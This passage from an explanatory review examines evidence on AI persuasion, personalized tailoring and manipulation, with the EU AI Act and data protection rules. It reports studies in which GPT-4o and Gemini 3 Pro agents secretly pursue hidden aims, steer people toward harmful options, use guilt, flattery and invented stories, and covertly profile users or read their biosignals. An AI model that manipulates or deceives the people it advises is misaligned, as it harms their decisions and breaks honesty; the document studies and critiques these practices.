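For their second experiment, Caffier and colleagues replaced the human writers but kept the same GPT-4.5 posts. The writers in the first experiment were 16 graduate and postgraduate students with training in behavioral science, who wrote for many different groups. The new writers were 164 ordinary Americans, who tailored their posts only to their own group. The team told them to think about what would convince them personally to donate, and promised $10 for each of the ten most successful posts.

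The team thinks the result was better because the new writers understood their readers better. That could explain a gain for the human posts, but not for GPT-4.5's. If the explanation is right, tailoring should have helped the human posts more than GPT-4.5's, but the experiment found no significant difference. The tests of tailoring's effect on donations combine both sets of posts, so they don't establish that GPT-4.5's tailored posts raised more money than its generic ones.

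Another weakness is the small number of generic posts. GPT-4.5 wrote 288 tailored posts for the first experiment but only 12 generic ones, two for each charity, and the team reused those 12 in the second. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between participants and between charities, but not between individual posts. A few unusually weak generic posts could therefore make tailoring look more effective than it is, and a few strong ones could hide a benefit.

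Participants also saw all six posts together and divided one small sum among them. A tailored post could gain money that would otherwise have gone to another charity on the page, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring increases the total that people give.

Caffier and colleagues advise charities to use generic appeals when their information about donors is unreliable. The ratings support this advice, since GPT-4.5's posts tailored to the wrong profile scored clearly lower than its generic ones. But in the second experiment, the mistailored posts raised almost exactly as much money as the generic posts. On those figures, a charity with poor data would lose very little by tailoring. The mistailored posts were also written for a completely reversed profile, which is a more extreme error than most charities would make.

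The choice of writer mattered about as much as tailoring did. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's posts received 13.3% of the bonus on average and the human posts received 10.5%. This gap of 2.8 points was close to the 2.6-point difference for tailoring. In the first experiment, the gap between GPT-4.5 and the human writers was 1.5 points. A charity that replaced a volunteer's generic post with one by GPT-4.5 could gain about as much as it would from tailoring, without knowing anything about its readers.

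### Political messages with up to nine facts about the reader

Microtargeting means using personal data to tailor a message to an individual or a small group. Hackenburg and Margetts tested it with 8,587 Americans, far more people than in the donation experiments. Participants first gave ten facts about themselves: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. For the tailored messages, GPT-4 received one, three, five, seven or nine of these facts and wrote about 200 words on one of four issues while the participant waited. Its instructions were to use the facts to choose its arguments, tone and style, but not to mention them. The table shows how many percentage points each message raised agreement, compared with reading nothing.

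| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic message on China and NATO, and not significantly better or worse on the other two issues. On average, the generic message did 1.4 points better, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.23). A rough calculation from that p-value puts the true effect of tailoring between 3.6 points worse and just under one point better. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from this method.

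More information didn't help either. Each additional fact changed the effect by 0.13 points on average (p = 0.20), and no fact was significantly more useful than another.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may be the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also be inaccurate about what particular groups believe, or it may write as if everyone in a group were typical of it, which produces messages that feel like stereotypes.

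The tailoring may also have been too faint. Readers of tailored messages were only about four percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say that the message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to them. That is a weak result for a perception check, perhaps because the prompt told GPT-4 to hide the information it had about the reader. Faint tailoring would explain why the tailored messages were no better than the generic ones, but not why they did worse on China and NATO.

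In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Margetts said that the result challenged technology leaders' claims about microtargeting and showed how persuasive GPT's untargeted "best message" was. But in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that testing one model with one style of prompt cannot settle whether tailoring helps, and they expect other experiments to find benefits.

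Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 Americans, and one on how schools handle controversial subjects, with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion. To tailor its messages, it used the person's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology. The persuasive messages and conversations mostly changed opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did about as well as the generic one. The team estimates that it could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so tailoring may still have a smaller benefit.

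Argyle and colleagues also compared the texts and found that the tailored and generic messages differed in presentation, though one-sentence summaries of their main arguments were very similar. This helps isolate the effect of presentation, but it means the experiment hardly tested whether different people need different arguments. The Elaboration Likelihood Model gives more reason to expect a benefit from tailoring the arguments than from tailoring their presentation, since it treats an argument as information that matters to a particular person.

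### A debate experiment and its correction

Reviews often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that AI can use personal data effectively. The researchers recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute written debates on subjects such as school uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly chosen side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 was instructed to use this information to choose arguments more likely to convince the person.

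The researchers measured agreement before and after the debate. The table compares each group with people who debated a human opponent without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

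Only GPT-4 with personal data did significantly better than the human opponents. The paper also reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which is the odds ratio of 1.812 converted to a percentage (1.812/(1 + 1.812)). That percentage leaves out cases where the two were equally persuasive, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64% of its opponents.

The original paper directly compared GPT-4 with and without personal data and reported a significant advantage for the version with it (p = 0.04). This comparison is needed to show that personal data made the difference. GPT-4 beat people by a significant margin only when it had the data, but one significant result and one non-significant result can come from effects that don't differ significantly from each other.

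Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected that p-value to 0.07 in September 2026, in *Author Correction*. The estimated gain from personal data is still large, at 49% higher odds, but the confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. Salvi and colleagues now urge caution in crediting personalization for GPT-4's success. Noels and colleagues describe the benefit of personal data as significant, but their survey only covers research up to October 2025.

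The experiment is still one of the better reasons to think that tailoring could work. It had only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, so it could easily have missed a useful effect. The prompt also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, too few to win by supplying many facts. Choosing the right argument for the reader may matter more when messages are that short.

Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personal data changed which issues GPT-4 raised, because its writing style hardly differed whether or not it had the data. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, tailoring changed the presentation but left the main arguments much the same, and it didn't make the messages more persuasive. Tailoring may therefore work mainly through the choice of argument. An experimenter could test this by giving GPT-4 a fixed list of arguments and letting it tailor either the selection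 or the wording.

### Tailoring compared with other ways to make AI persuasive

An operator who wants a more persuasive agent can also choose a different model, train it further or change its instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared these options in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model, typically for nine minutes.

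The team tested three ways of using personal information. One method put the person's initial rating and their written reasons for it in the prompt. The other two also used nine demographic and political facts, one to train the model on earlier conversations and the other to train a reward model, which predicts which of several possible replies will be most persuasive. On average, personalization increased the effect of a conversation by 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

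| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of an August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| A reward model that chooses the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personal information | 0.43 |

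The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the team attributes the difference between them to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

The average conversation changed opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization added about 5%. Prompting models to use facts worked better than any other strategy the team tested, including storytelling. Models were generally more persuasive when they made more factual claims, with each extra claim associated with a gain of 0.30 points. If that relationship is causal, personalization had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims.

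The ranking is less one-sided for commercial models than it looks in the table. These models already have extensive post-training, and the reward model added only 0.63 points, not much more than personalization did. A charity would probably build its agent on a commercial model, and it can't post-train GPT-4o the way OpenAI does. It could more easily choose a better model and ask it for facts.

The 0.43 points measure only part of what an agent gains by adapting to a person: what a profile adds to a conversation that is already responsive. Models without personal information could still read the person's replies and answer their objections. Much of what a profile contains, such as the person's reasons for an opinion, may come up in the conversation anyway.

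Some of the more effective changes made the models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, raters judged 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. An agent can therefore be persuasive and misleading without knowing anything about the recipient.

### How many comparisons with people tested tailoring

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that compared AI persuaders with human ones. The seven suitable studies from before late May 2025 had 17,422 participants and provided 12 comparisons. The average difference between AI and people was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

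About three-quarters of the variation around that average reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks from vaccine messages to quizzes, so the average doesn't describe any particular agent well. It also predates the experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money than professional fundraisers did.

Only one of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues involved personalization, the debates by Salvi and colleagues, so the meta-analysis can't show whether tailoring helps. It included only studies with a human persuader, which ruled out experiments like Hackenburg and Margetts', in which GPT-4 wrote every message. Those experiments give better evidence about tailoring because the same writer produces both the tailored and the generic messages.

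### The case for tailoring

Noels and colleagues argue that researchers should ask which method of personalization works best and how much it adds, rather than whether personalization helps. They reason that an agent that knows its recipient has more options than one that doesn't, because it can tailor its message or fall back on the generic one. On this view, when tailoring fails, researchers have not yet learned how to do it.

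The argument holds only if the agent can predict which of its options will persuade which reader. GPT-4 failed to do this when it wrote about sanctions on China. It could have ignored the reader's profile and written the generic argument, but it wrote a tailored message that was nearly five points less persuasive.

Testing messages on people first is one way to improve the choice. In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested a set of political messages and used machine learning to find which worked best for which groups. On a single issue, targeting by party affiliation increased persuasion by about 70%, but adding more characteristics did not help further. A large charity could do the same by sending several appeals at random and recording who gives, which would rely on evidence about donors instead of a language model's assumptions about them.

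Better information about the recipient might help too. Most of these experiments used demographic facts, which are a poor guide to why someone holds an opinion or gives to charity. In some trials, including those in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated messages matched to their traits higher than generic ones. Knowing a person's own reasons may help more. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which GPT-4 addressed people's particular conspiracy beliefs and reduced them by about a fifth, an effect that lasted two months. But the control group discussed an unrelated topic, so the experiment doesn't show whether a generic argument against the same conspiracy theory would have worked as well.

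Tailoring may also make another technique more effective. According to the same survey, Timm and colleagues found that personalization alone could do worse than a simple baseline but worked well when an AI used it to present statistics. Because the statistics were invented, an honest fundraiser could not copy this method.

### The case for general persuasive skill

The largest experiments, by contrast, found little or no benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit, Argyle and colleagues detected none, and the experiments with 76,977 people found a small one. According to Noels and colleagues, Lin and colleagues removed the personalization from an AI's conversations about Poland's presidential election and found that broad arguments worked just as well. When Lin's team told an AI not to use facts or evidence, its persuasive effect fell by more than half.

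People may also expect too much of tailoring because simulations exaggerate its effect. The survey describes an experiment by Doudkin and colleagues in which simulated users responded strongly to personalized chatbots that encouraged greener habits. Real people changed their behavior no more with the personalized chatbots than with non-personalized ones.

Most of current agents' persuasiveness therefore probably comes from general skill, which an operator can use without collecting data or guessing correctly about the recipient. Tailoring a political argument with demographic facts and a simple prompt probably adds less than one point on a 100-point scale.

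The evidence is weaker for donations. Nearly all the large experiments measured opinions, and facts about an issue were better at changing opinions than at getting people to sign petitions. Of the experiments here, only the two with posts for cancer charities compared how much real money the messages raised, and tailored posts raised more in one of them. That success may have depended on human writers who were appealing to people like themselves. Neither experiment tailored posts to personality, so neither shows whether a donor's Big Five scores would help an agent raise more than a good generic appeal.

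## How manipulation is defined, tested and restricted

An appeal can be manipulative even if it raises no more money than a generic message would. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to make their own decision, and on many accounts manipulation always causes some of it. Outcome harm is anything bad that follows from the decision, such as losing money. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm, for example if someone convinces a parent to serve a nutritious meal and neither knows the child is allergic to it.

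### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Four ideas recur, and most definitions combine some of them:

- Deception, which means causing someone to believe something false. El-Sayed and colleagues treat this as only one kind of manipulation, because a person can play on someone's emotions without saying anything untrue.
- Hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. The philosopher Michael Klenk objects that manipulation need not be hidden. A parent who sighs that nobody ever visits may be manipulating a son who sees exactly what is going on.
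- Exploiting a weakness, such as a common bias in judgment or one person's low self-esteem.
- Getting around a person's reasoning. Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influence that bypasses reasoning, because the person is unaware of it, from influence that counters reasoning by arousing feelings that pull against the person's own judgment.

El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI's output manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in a way that is likely to degrade someone's decision-making. They don't require the manipulation to be hidden.

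An appeal is not manipulative under any of these accounts just because it is emotional. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account. For example, sadness about a real fox that has lost her den is a reasonable response to the facts and can be a good reason to donate.

### Three appeals compared

Suppose an agent for the wildlife charity profiles three people. It decides Anna likes figures, and sends her the true cost and survival rate of moving an animal. It decides Ben is anxious, and tells him that animals will die this week because people like him looked away. It sends Carla the story of the vixen, which it has made up, much as researchers told the agents called Alex to do.

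| Account | Figures for Anna | Guilt for Ben | Invented story for Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | No | No, if animals really will die | Yes |
| Hidden influence | Only the profiling is hidden | The guilt is obvious, but the reason for choosing it is hidden | Yes, because the story works only if Carla thinks it is true |
| Exploiting a weakness | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Getting around reasoning | No | Yes, if guilt overrides his judgment | Her reasoning may be sound, but it starts from a false premise |

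Carla's case is the easiest to judge. She may think carefully and still decide wrongly, because the agent has given her false evidence. The judgment would be the same if she were the most level-headed of the three, or if the agent had sent everyone the same false evidence.

Anna's appeal is acceptable on every account as long as the figures give a fair picture, but a true figure can mislead. If the survival rate is nine in ten only because the charity stopped counting after a week, the agent would be cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues list among the techniques AI uses to persuade.

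Ben's case is the hardest, because if €5 would save an animal, perhaps he should feel a little guilty about refusing, and a friend might tell him so. But the agent chose guilt because Ben finds it harder to bear than Anna does, not because he has more to feel guilty about.

### Ordinary communication or covert profiling

El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent process harm in personalization, and suggest that a speaker can have a responsibility to personalize rational arguments. For example, someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for taking a break that apply to them. The researchers add that arguments in technical language the listener can't follow don't count as rational persuasion. On this view, tailoring is an everyday part of teaching and medicine, and its morality depends on the message.

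The opposing view is that covert psychological profiling is wrong even if every statement the agent makes is true. One argument is that people normally protect themselves by asking what the other side wants and how it is trying to get it. Even if Anna allows for a charity wanting her money, she can't allow for a personality profile she doesn't know about. Another argument is that an agent with a hundred true facts can pick the five that a particular person is least able to put in perspective. A third is that the person never agreed to the assessment. People found the chatbot that secretly assessed their Big Five traits just as natural as one that was only getting to know them.

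An agent can profile thousands of people at once, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that nobody reviews most of its conversations. This makes its tailoring harder to defend on the grounds that people assess each other all the time without asking permission. A good fundraiser notices when a donor is nervous, but the fundraiser sees only what the donor shows and can talk to only a few people a day, and the donor can assess the fundraiser too.

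The two sides would probably agree about Ben, since El-Sayed and colleagues also warn that an AI could identify highly neurotic people and frighten them into acting. They disagree about Anna. One way to judge such cases is to ask whether the agent could explain its choice without weakening the appeal. Saying "We sent you figures because you seem to like them" would weaken it little, while "We made you feel guilty because you seem anxious" probably would do more harm to it. Anna might still resent the profiling, but her complaint would then be more about privacy than manipulation.

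### Agents with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an agent secretly works against the person it is advising. The study assigned 233 people to either financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each person worked through three scenarios, which described a user's needs and offered one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one harmful tracker might not exist, another cost more than the budget, and the third looked cheap but needed a subscription.

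Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns to one of three agents based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The first agent was neutral and tried to help. The second secretly aimed to steer the person to a harmful option, and earned 100 points for one particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

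| Participants who switched to | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful option (financial) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| The best option (financial) | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| A harmful option (emotional) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| The best option (emotional) | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The percentages are shares of all decisions. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures, which would narrow the gap but leave it large.)

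The neutral agent was trying to help people choose well, so each gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. A control group that talked to no agent, or chatted about something else, would have shown how much of each gap was harm.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to make an agent manipulative, since adding a list of tactics made almost no difference. But besides its hidden aim, the agent without the list had instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, emotions and the vulnerabilities associated with their personality. All three agents, including the neutral one, received participants' scores on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, so the experiment can't show whether knowing someone's personality made manipulation more effective.

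The agent with the list mostly relied on pleasant tactics. In the emotional scenarios, it used "pleasure induction" in 45.8% of its replies and guilt in 5.1%. More than three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative agent still described it as helpful. Flattery from an adviser is harder to recognize than a guilt appeal because it can look like kindness.

Participants made hypothetical choices on behalf of an imaginary user, so they had little reason to be careful. The researchers rightly excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, so the people most like Ben may be missing from the results. Lower self-esteem was associated with worse financial decisions (p = 0.03), but self-esteem was one of many characteristics the team examined.

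A charity's agent usually states its aim openly, so these results apply more directly to an assistant that presents itself as impartial but secretly works for a seller.

### Google DeepMind's tests

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a much larger set of experiments, which tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In one condition, the prompt also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, it instead told the model not to invent information or deceive. A control group read cards that favored one side.

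The team used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. That model flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of replies generated with instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% of those generated without them.

More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence:

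| Subject | Where the AI beat the cards | Where instructions to manipulate made it more effective |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Strengthening beliefs, reversing them, and getting people to invest part of a bonus | Strengthening beliefs |
| Public policy | Strengthening beliefs, reversing them, and getting people to sign a petition | Nowhere |
| Supplements | Reversing beliefs, but only with instructions to manipulate | Reversing beliefs |

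In the policy experiments, participants could also donate some or all of a $3 bonus (£3 in the UK and ₹180 in India) to a civic organization that shared their final view, not knowing that it was fictional. The share of people who donated did not differ significantly between the AI conversations and the cards. As in the petition experiments by Hackenburg's team, changes in opinion poorly predicted what people did.

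Conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less change in beliefs and behavior, but Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct these correlations for the number of tests. The recorded donation conversations showed the same pattern for guilt. In both cases, the resistance may have come before the appeals. The results are a reason to doubt that guilt is a powerful tool, but they don't show that it backfires.

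The 8.8% figure also depends on how the team defined manipulation. If manipulation means hidden influence, both versions of the model manipulated people in every conversation, because both had a hidden goal, and 8.8% is far too low. The team's count would include Ben's guilt appeal even if the guilt was deserved, but it could miss Carla's invented vixen, because no cue on the list covers made-up stories in general.

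Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalized techniques and vulnerable people for future research. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so findings from one country may not apply in another.

### An agent that read people's bodies

Unlike a personality profile, a person's bodily signals change during a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told*, a small experiment from November 2026, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people better if it secretly received such signals. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors. Each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose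 a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the signals nor these instructions.

The first two conversations, one of each kind, took place before participants knew about the sensing. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Even the better rating was below the middle of the scale. Across all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. (The team left out three in which the person had started out neutral.)

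These large differences may not come from the signals, because the sensing version also had extra instructions. An instruction to think about the person's feelings could have helped by itself. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 comparisons when the model had both the signals and the instructions, and in only 38 when it had the instructions alone. This suggests that the signals matter and shows that the model visibly reacted to them, but it doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly. An experimenter could test that by sending the model another person's heart rate.

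The replies also differed in style. With sensing, 68% of the chatbot's replies in an average conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without it. Participants may simply have preferred a chatbot that asked fewer questions. Each conversation was also about a different topic, which adds noise in such a small sample. The experiment justifies a larger one, but it is not yet good evidence that an agent can use a person's pulse to change their mind.

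### Does telling people protect them?

After the second conversation, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupils. Before this disclosure, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when it used sensing. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points. The change in people's opinions showed no corresponding drop, so participants may have judged the chatbot more harshly without becoming more resistant to it. However, the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also have affected the ratings.

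Other evidence also suggests that a warning changes people's opinion of a message more than the message's effect on them. Disclosure made no detectable difference in the iPhone experiment by Matz's team, and warnings did not eliminate microtargeting's advantage in Carrella and colleagues' experiments. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a study by Gamage and colleagues in which labels on AI-made social media posts changed people's beliefs about whether an AI was involved but had little effect on whether they engaged with the posts.

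Sabour and colleagues provide an indirect test of whether suspicion protects people from manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive when the agent had both a hidden aim and a list of tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden aim. Yet harmful choices were about equally common in the two groups. If suspicion protected people, the more suspicious group should have made fewer harmful choices, unless the tactics canceled out the benefit.

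Warnings may fail partly because they seldom tell people what to do differently. A participant in the sensing experiment knew about the biosignals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Similarly, someone who learns that a message suits their personality still doesn't know which sentence to distrust, or how much.

Disclosure can still matter morally. If Anna knows about the profile and doesn't mind, the objection to hidden influence no longer applies. But knowing that an agent is exploiting his anxiety doesn't make Ben less anxious, so he would benefit more from being able to turn the profiling off. *Sensed but Not Told* recommends such a control, which would remove both the signals and the instructions to use them without taking away the service.

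### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI outright. According to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines on them are not binding. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, explains that several conditions must all hold. Ben's guilt appeal shows how they work:

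1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The charity does.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Guilt aimed at an anxious person could qualify, since Privacy World (2025), a legal blog, describes manipulative techniques as ones that exploit biases or psychological vulnerabilities.
3. The aim or effect is to materially distort behavior. The system must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and cause a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is hard to prove for one person, because even a good experiment shows only how many extra people gave, not whether Ben was one of them.
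4. The result is significant harm, or harm of that kind is reasonably likely. A €5 donation would almost certainly fall short.

The harm threshold therefore keeps most small appeals outside the ban. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The factors in the guidelines include the harm's severity, cumulative effects, scale and reversibility, and the person's vulnerability. An agent that returned to Ben every week until he had given away his savings could well meet the threshold. It is less clear how a court would treat an agent that takes €5 from each of a million people, since the total is large but nobody loses much.

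Anna's figures would fail the second condition, so the ban doesn't cover them. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Carla's invented story is clearly deceptive, but a small donation would also fall below the harm threshold. Fraud laws suit her case better because they don't require a large loss.

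Lawyers disagree about whether the ban requires intent. Privacy World reads the guidelines to mean that the provider or user of a system must intend to cause significant harm when the techniques are purposefully manipulative. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that no human needs to intend to deceive, as long as the system uses the techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers deliberately widened the ban to cover unintended effects. The words "objective or effect" in the Act support the wider reading. This matters for agents that learn from rewards, because such an agent could discover that guilt works on anxious people even if its operator never thought of it.

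A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities, and it also has a harm threshold. The Act's explanatory text links these vulnerabilities to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Personality isn't on that list. An anxiety disorder might count as a disability, but a high neuroticism score alone would not. An agent that exploits neuroticism is therefore more likely to fall under the first ban, as a manipulative technique, than under this one.

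The Act also has weaker rules about disclosure. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI to infer emotions from biometric data must also tell the people concerned. The rule on emotions could apply to the headset, but not to a personality profile that an agent infers from the content of someone's messages.

### Data protection and profiling

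Data protection law has no harm threshold of this kind. It regulates the profile, so it can apply before the agent has sent anything. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which exists in similar EU and UK versions, an inferred trait counts as personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, even if the inference is wrong. A charity that profiles donors has to answer several questions:

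- Does it have a lawful basis under Article 6, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the donor's rights don't override?
- Does the profile include special category data, such as health, religion or political opinions? If so, it also needs to meet a condition in Article 9, such as explicit consent.
- Has it told donors about the profiling and what it is for?
- Can donors refuse? They have an absolute right to object to direct marketing, including any profiling for that purpose.

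The special categories of personal data don't match the distinction between harmless and manipulative tailoring. The cancer charity posts used people's religiosity and political leaning, which the law protects more strictly than extraversion. Neuroticism is in between, because a neuroticism score is not a diagnosis, but an agent that concludes someone has an anxiety disorder has inferred health data.

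Agents make this worse because they can infer sensitive data without being asked. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warns that an agent may process such data incidentally, and that the organization then needs both an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 condition. It also warns that open-ended tasks can lead organizations to define their purposes too broadly. "Raise as much as you can" is one such task, since almost any fact about a donor might help.

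The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, applied these rules to AI advertising in November 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) reaches the central conclusion that language models and agents create no new data protection requirements for online advertising, although they can change how organizations need to apply the existing ones. The report makes several points that bear on a tailoring agent:

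- An organization can't transfer its responsibility by leaving a campaign to an agent. A charity would still have to answer for a profile that its software built unprompted.
- Systems may combine what people say in a conversation with their behavior and other signals to infer things they wouldn't reasonably expect. Organizations need to know which inferences influence the choice of advertisement, and whether any involve special category data.
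- People need to be able to recognize advertising and understand how their prompts, earlier interactions or inferred interests affect what they see.
- Organizations that buy a system need evidence about its data and controls, and shouldn't rely on labels or contracts alone.

The point about unexpected inferences is the hardest for personality tailoring to meet. Someone who asks a charity's chatbot how it spends its money probably doesn't expect it to estimate their neuroticism. The charity would also struggle to say which inferences influenced a message if it had just given a model the whole conversation and told it to be persuasive, because the model might tailor its reply without writing down a trait.

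The ICO also sees possible benefits, because some new advertising models use less detailed signals or give fewer companies access to personal information. A charity that sends everyone its best generic appeal avoids most of these questions, and the evidence so far suggests it would usually lose little money.

Legal rules alone may not prevent manipulation. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) found that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has not yet made it clearer how well large platforms prevent harm from their advertising systems. It warns that the growing use of AI could worsen the conflict between the online advertising market and the aims of EU law on privacy and user safety.

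### What developers forbid and measure

Model developers can set stricter limits than the law does. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues found that developers' policies concentrated on harmful outcomes, such as content that encourages self-harm. That approach works when almost everyone agrees that the outcome is bad, but less well for persuasion, where the same advice can help one person and harm another. Encouraging calorie counting, for example, is dangerous for someone who is already underweight.

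In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, came closer to a rule about tailoring. It allowed general political persuasion but prohibited content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. A fundraising appeal for a wildlife charity isn't political, so this rule would not protect Ben.

Google has published results on manipulation in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model and its tests, and Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind them. They measure process as well as outcomes, which goes further than the EU's ban, since the ban applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. They studied smaller harms mainly because causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical. They also wanted to detect a variety of harms, including less serious ones,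 and argue that small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society.

El-Sayed and colleagues also propose technical safeguards, such as training a separate model to recognize manipulation and rewarding models for avoiding it. Operators can't assume that such safeguards already work. In the experiments, GPT-4o pursued hidden aims against the people it was advising, and Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues in almost a third of its replies when prompted to. A filter for guilt or false urgency would also be of limited use against an agent that flatters. It couldn't determine from the text alone whether the vixen exists, or whether the agent chose guilt because the recipient was anxious.

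## Evidence from use outside the laboratory

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI agents to argue with Reddit users who didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers compared personalized replies with generic ones. Political campaigns, fraudsters and governments have also used AI to influence people, but they seldom compare different kinds of messages, and few publish what they learn.

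### How the Reddit experiment worked

The agents posted in r/ChangeMyView, a community of almost four million users who state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft summary that the team wrote while the experiment was still running, describes the procedure:

1. A language model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
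2. The team randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply.
3. For personalized replies, a model read up to 100 of the author's latest posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
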